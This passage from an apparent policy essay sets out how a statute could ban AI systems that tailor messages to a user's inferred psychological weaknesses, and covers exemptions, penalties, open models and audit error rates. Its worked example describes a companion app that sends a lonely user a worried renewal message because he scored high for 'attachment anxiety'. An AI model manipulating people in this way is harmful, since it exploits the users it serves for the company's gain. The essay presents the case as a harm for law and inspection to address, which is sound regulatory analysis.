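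This scheme has the advantage of covering both accurate and inaccurate inferences. An employer may reject someone because of a false score, and a company can use an accurate one to exploit them. Better emotion detectors would reduce the first problem but worsen the second, so a ban based on Horiuchi's reasoning would still apply.

Horiuchi admits that the thresholds are provisional and untested. Terms such as "core attribute" need judgement, and companies might classify their own products leniently. A critic could also ask why the law should regulate inferences instead of banning the harmful use directly. Horiuchi agrees that a direct ban is better where lawmakers can define the harmful act, but argues that inferences also need rules before anyone uses them, because companies can store and transfer them. Character.AI, for example, planned during its bankruptcy to auction the private chats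 of more than 21 million American accounts, and 42 attorneys general objected, according to California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The buyer of such an archive can draw inferences from it that the original company never drew.

### A combined clause

Each trigger is easy to evade on its own and covers too much, so a sensible statute would combine them:

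A ban could prohibit anyone from supplying or using an AI system that chooses the content, wording or timing of a message because of a psychological weakness it has inferred in the recipient, where the system is set to obtain a particular decision from that person. "Psychological weakness" would mean a fear, compulsion, state of distress or emotional dependence, whatever the company calls it and whether or not the inference is correct. The ban would not apply if the recipient, after a clear explanation, had asked for this kind of influence and could stop it at any time. The authority would not need to show that the message changed a decision or caused harm.

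Paragraph 3 exempts the smoker's app. Because it requires a request, the companion company could not qualify merely by disclosing what it inferred. The ban would still cover the church's chatbot if the church had set it to raise attendance, so a legislature worried about freedom of expression might limit the clause to purchases and subscriptions. Voters would then lose a protection that Alegre thinks they should have.

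### Burden of proof, exemptions and review

The regulator should prove that the company used the technique, and the company should prove any exemption. Horiuchi similarly requires anyone who wants an exception to a presumptive ban to show that it has a legal basis, is necessary and proportionate, and has no less restrictive alternative. A company shouldn't benefit from keeping no logs, but presuming that it broke the ban would be harsh when the fine is large. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights accepted presumptions against defendants only within reasonable limits. Making failure to keep logs a separate offence with a smaller fine would be safer.

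Some services need exemptions because their users can't ask in advance. A caller to a crisis service may be in no state to read an explanation, so the service should be allowed to infer distress and respond to it for as long as the danger lasts. An exemption for therapy should depend on who chose the goal. It should cover a patient who agrees with her clinician to work on her fear of flying, but not a "wellness" app that uses that fear to sell her a course. China's measures exclude learning and education services altogether, which is simple but could encourage companies to present an AI companion as a tutor.

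A ban would also need to exempt research that uses informed volunteers or fictional accounts. Goutbeek writes that under EU law, studying a chatbot's clinical effects on psychiatric patients would require classifying it as a medical device and getting all the necessary approvals, even though the same patients already use it freely at home. A badly drafted ban could add another obstacle to such research.

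The statute should also record whether each technique is banned as a precaution or because it is an intrusion in itself. A precautionary ban might expire after three years unless new evidence supports it. Legislators should still check regularly whether the definitions of the other techniques have blocked useful products.

### Penalties and openly released models

Fines have to be large enough that a company should expect to lose money by breaking the rule. If the renewal message earns the companion company €1.2 million and the chance of being caught is one in five, the fine has to exceed €6 million. The AI Act allows fines far above that. China's highest fine under its companion measures is about $30,000, so Chinese companies presumably worry more about regulators suspending their service. AB 1883 sets a maximum of $500 per violation, which could still be expensive for a large employer if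 a court counted each monitored worker as a separate violation.

A fine is of little use against a bankrupt company, so the regulator also needs the power to order a company to delete the inferences and any model tuned on them, and to make that order binding on whoever buys the business.

Anyone can download an openly released model and turn it into a companion, and the original developer may never find out, so a ban would have to specify who is responsible. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* explains that the AI Act's prohibitions generally apply to placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. A ban could likewise cover a company that offers a companion, even if another developer made the underlying model. Horiuchi would add duties for the original developer only if it designs or markets the forbidden function, knows of a specific foreseeable use, or controls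 an important safeguard. App stores could refuse products without a completed assessment, as they must in China. None of these measures would reach someone who runs a manipulative companion on their own laptop, though that person would at least have chosen its settings.

### Inspecting the companion app

Since the user doesn't know about the profiling, the complaint will probably come from someone else. Suppose his sister uses the same app and got a plain renewal notice, while his companion told him on a Sunday night that it had been worrying he might leave. They compare messages, and she writes to the consumer authority.

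The authority first orders the company to preserve its message logs, training settings and version history. With the user's permission, it looks only at the renewal message and the inferences attached to it, not at all eight months of conversations. The log shows that he scored high for "attachment anxiety" and that the software picked the worried wording and the Sunday slot because of that score. The training settings reward only renewals.

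Meanwhile, the inspector has been running 200 pairs of fictional users for three months. The worried message goes to 148 of the lonely users and 9 of the gardeners, which confirms that the log entry was not an isolated case.

The company offers four defences. Its managers say that nobody decided to exploit loneliness, which matters for the fine but not for the order to stop. The company points to a line about personalized communications in its privacy policy, but the clause requires a request from the user. It shows that renewals stayed flat, which is irrelevant under paragraph 4. Finally, it says that many users enjoy being missed, and the authority replies that the company may offer the feature to those who ask for it.

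The authority orders the company to stop sending such messages, delete the scores, replace the component that learned to use them and tell the affected users what happened. It also fines the company because the company knew about the technique, even though it never learned whether the messages worked. The version history shows that an engineer asked in March whether the worried messages were fair, and nobody answered.

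### A tutor that notices frustration

A school gives its pupils maths tutoring software that adapts to their mood. When a 12-year-old gets three fractions wrong and types "this is stupid", the software infers that she is frustrated, offers an easier problem and reminds her that she solved a similar one on Tuesday.

Whether the AI Act's emotion ban applies to an AI tutor that detects a pupil's frustration depends on how it does so, though the pupil would have trouble seeing why the method should matter. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban doesn't apply if the tutor infers her frustration from what she writes. It does apply if the tutor infers it from her face or the way she hits the keys, because the guidelines treat typing patterns as biometric.

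The tutor is probably legal under the combined clause, because frustration over fractions is hardly a state of distress and helping a pupil with the next problem is not the same as obtaining a decision from her. Under Horiuchi's questions, the tutor would not be presumptively prohibited, because a momentary reaction is not a core attribute, but the pupil's age would trigger stronger safeguards. The strictest duties would apply if the school used the mood scores in her grades or penalised her for refusing them.

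A regulator could reasonably allow the tutor if the software deletes its inference about the pupil after each lesson and she can switch the feature off without losing the lessons. The answer would change if the tutor offered her parents a premium subscription when she was most discouraged, because its makers would then be using the same inference, possibly in the same words, to make a sale.

### Mistakes in an imperfect audit

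Any inspection will make some mistakes, and how many depends partly on how common the banned technique is. Suppose a regulator uses fictional users to audit 1,000 companion products. The test flags 90% of the products that use the technique, but also 10% of those that don't. Inspectors then check the records of every flagged product. They confirm 90% of the flagged products that use the technique and wrongly confirm 10% of those that don't.

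| | If 100 products use the technique | If 20 products use it |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders flagged by the test | 90 | 18 |
| Lawful products flagged by the test | 90 | 98 |
| Offenders banned after the records check | 81 | 16 |
| Lawful products banned after the records check | 9 | 10 |
| Offenders missed | 19 | 4 |

The records check prevents most wrongful bans, but it also causes the regulator to miss a few more offenders. Even with this check, when only 20 products use the technique, 10 of the 26 bans are mistakes. This example uses invented figures and treats the two checks' errors as unrelated. If both checks wrongly flagged the same unusual products, there would be more wrongful bans. A regulator that expects a technique to be rare should therefore start with products named in complaints and tips, where offenders are more common, instead of testing every product on the market.

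A milder measure than a ban may suit products that fail only one of the two checks. Goutbeek proposes an independent testing body modelled on Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars and publishes star ratings but cannot take a car off the road. When the Rover 100 received one star in 1997, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making it. Ratings may work less well for companion apps, because a user who has grown attached to one can't easily switch to a safer one.
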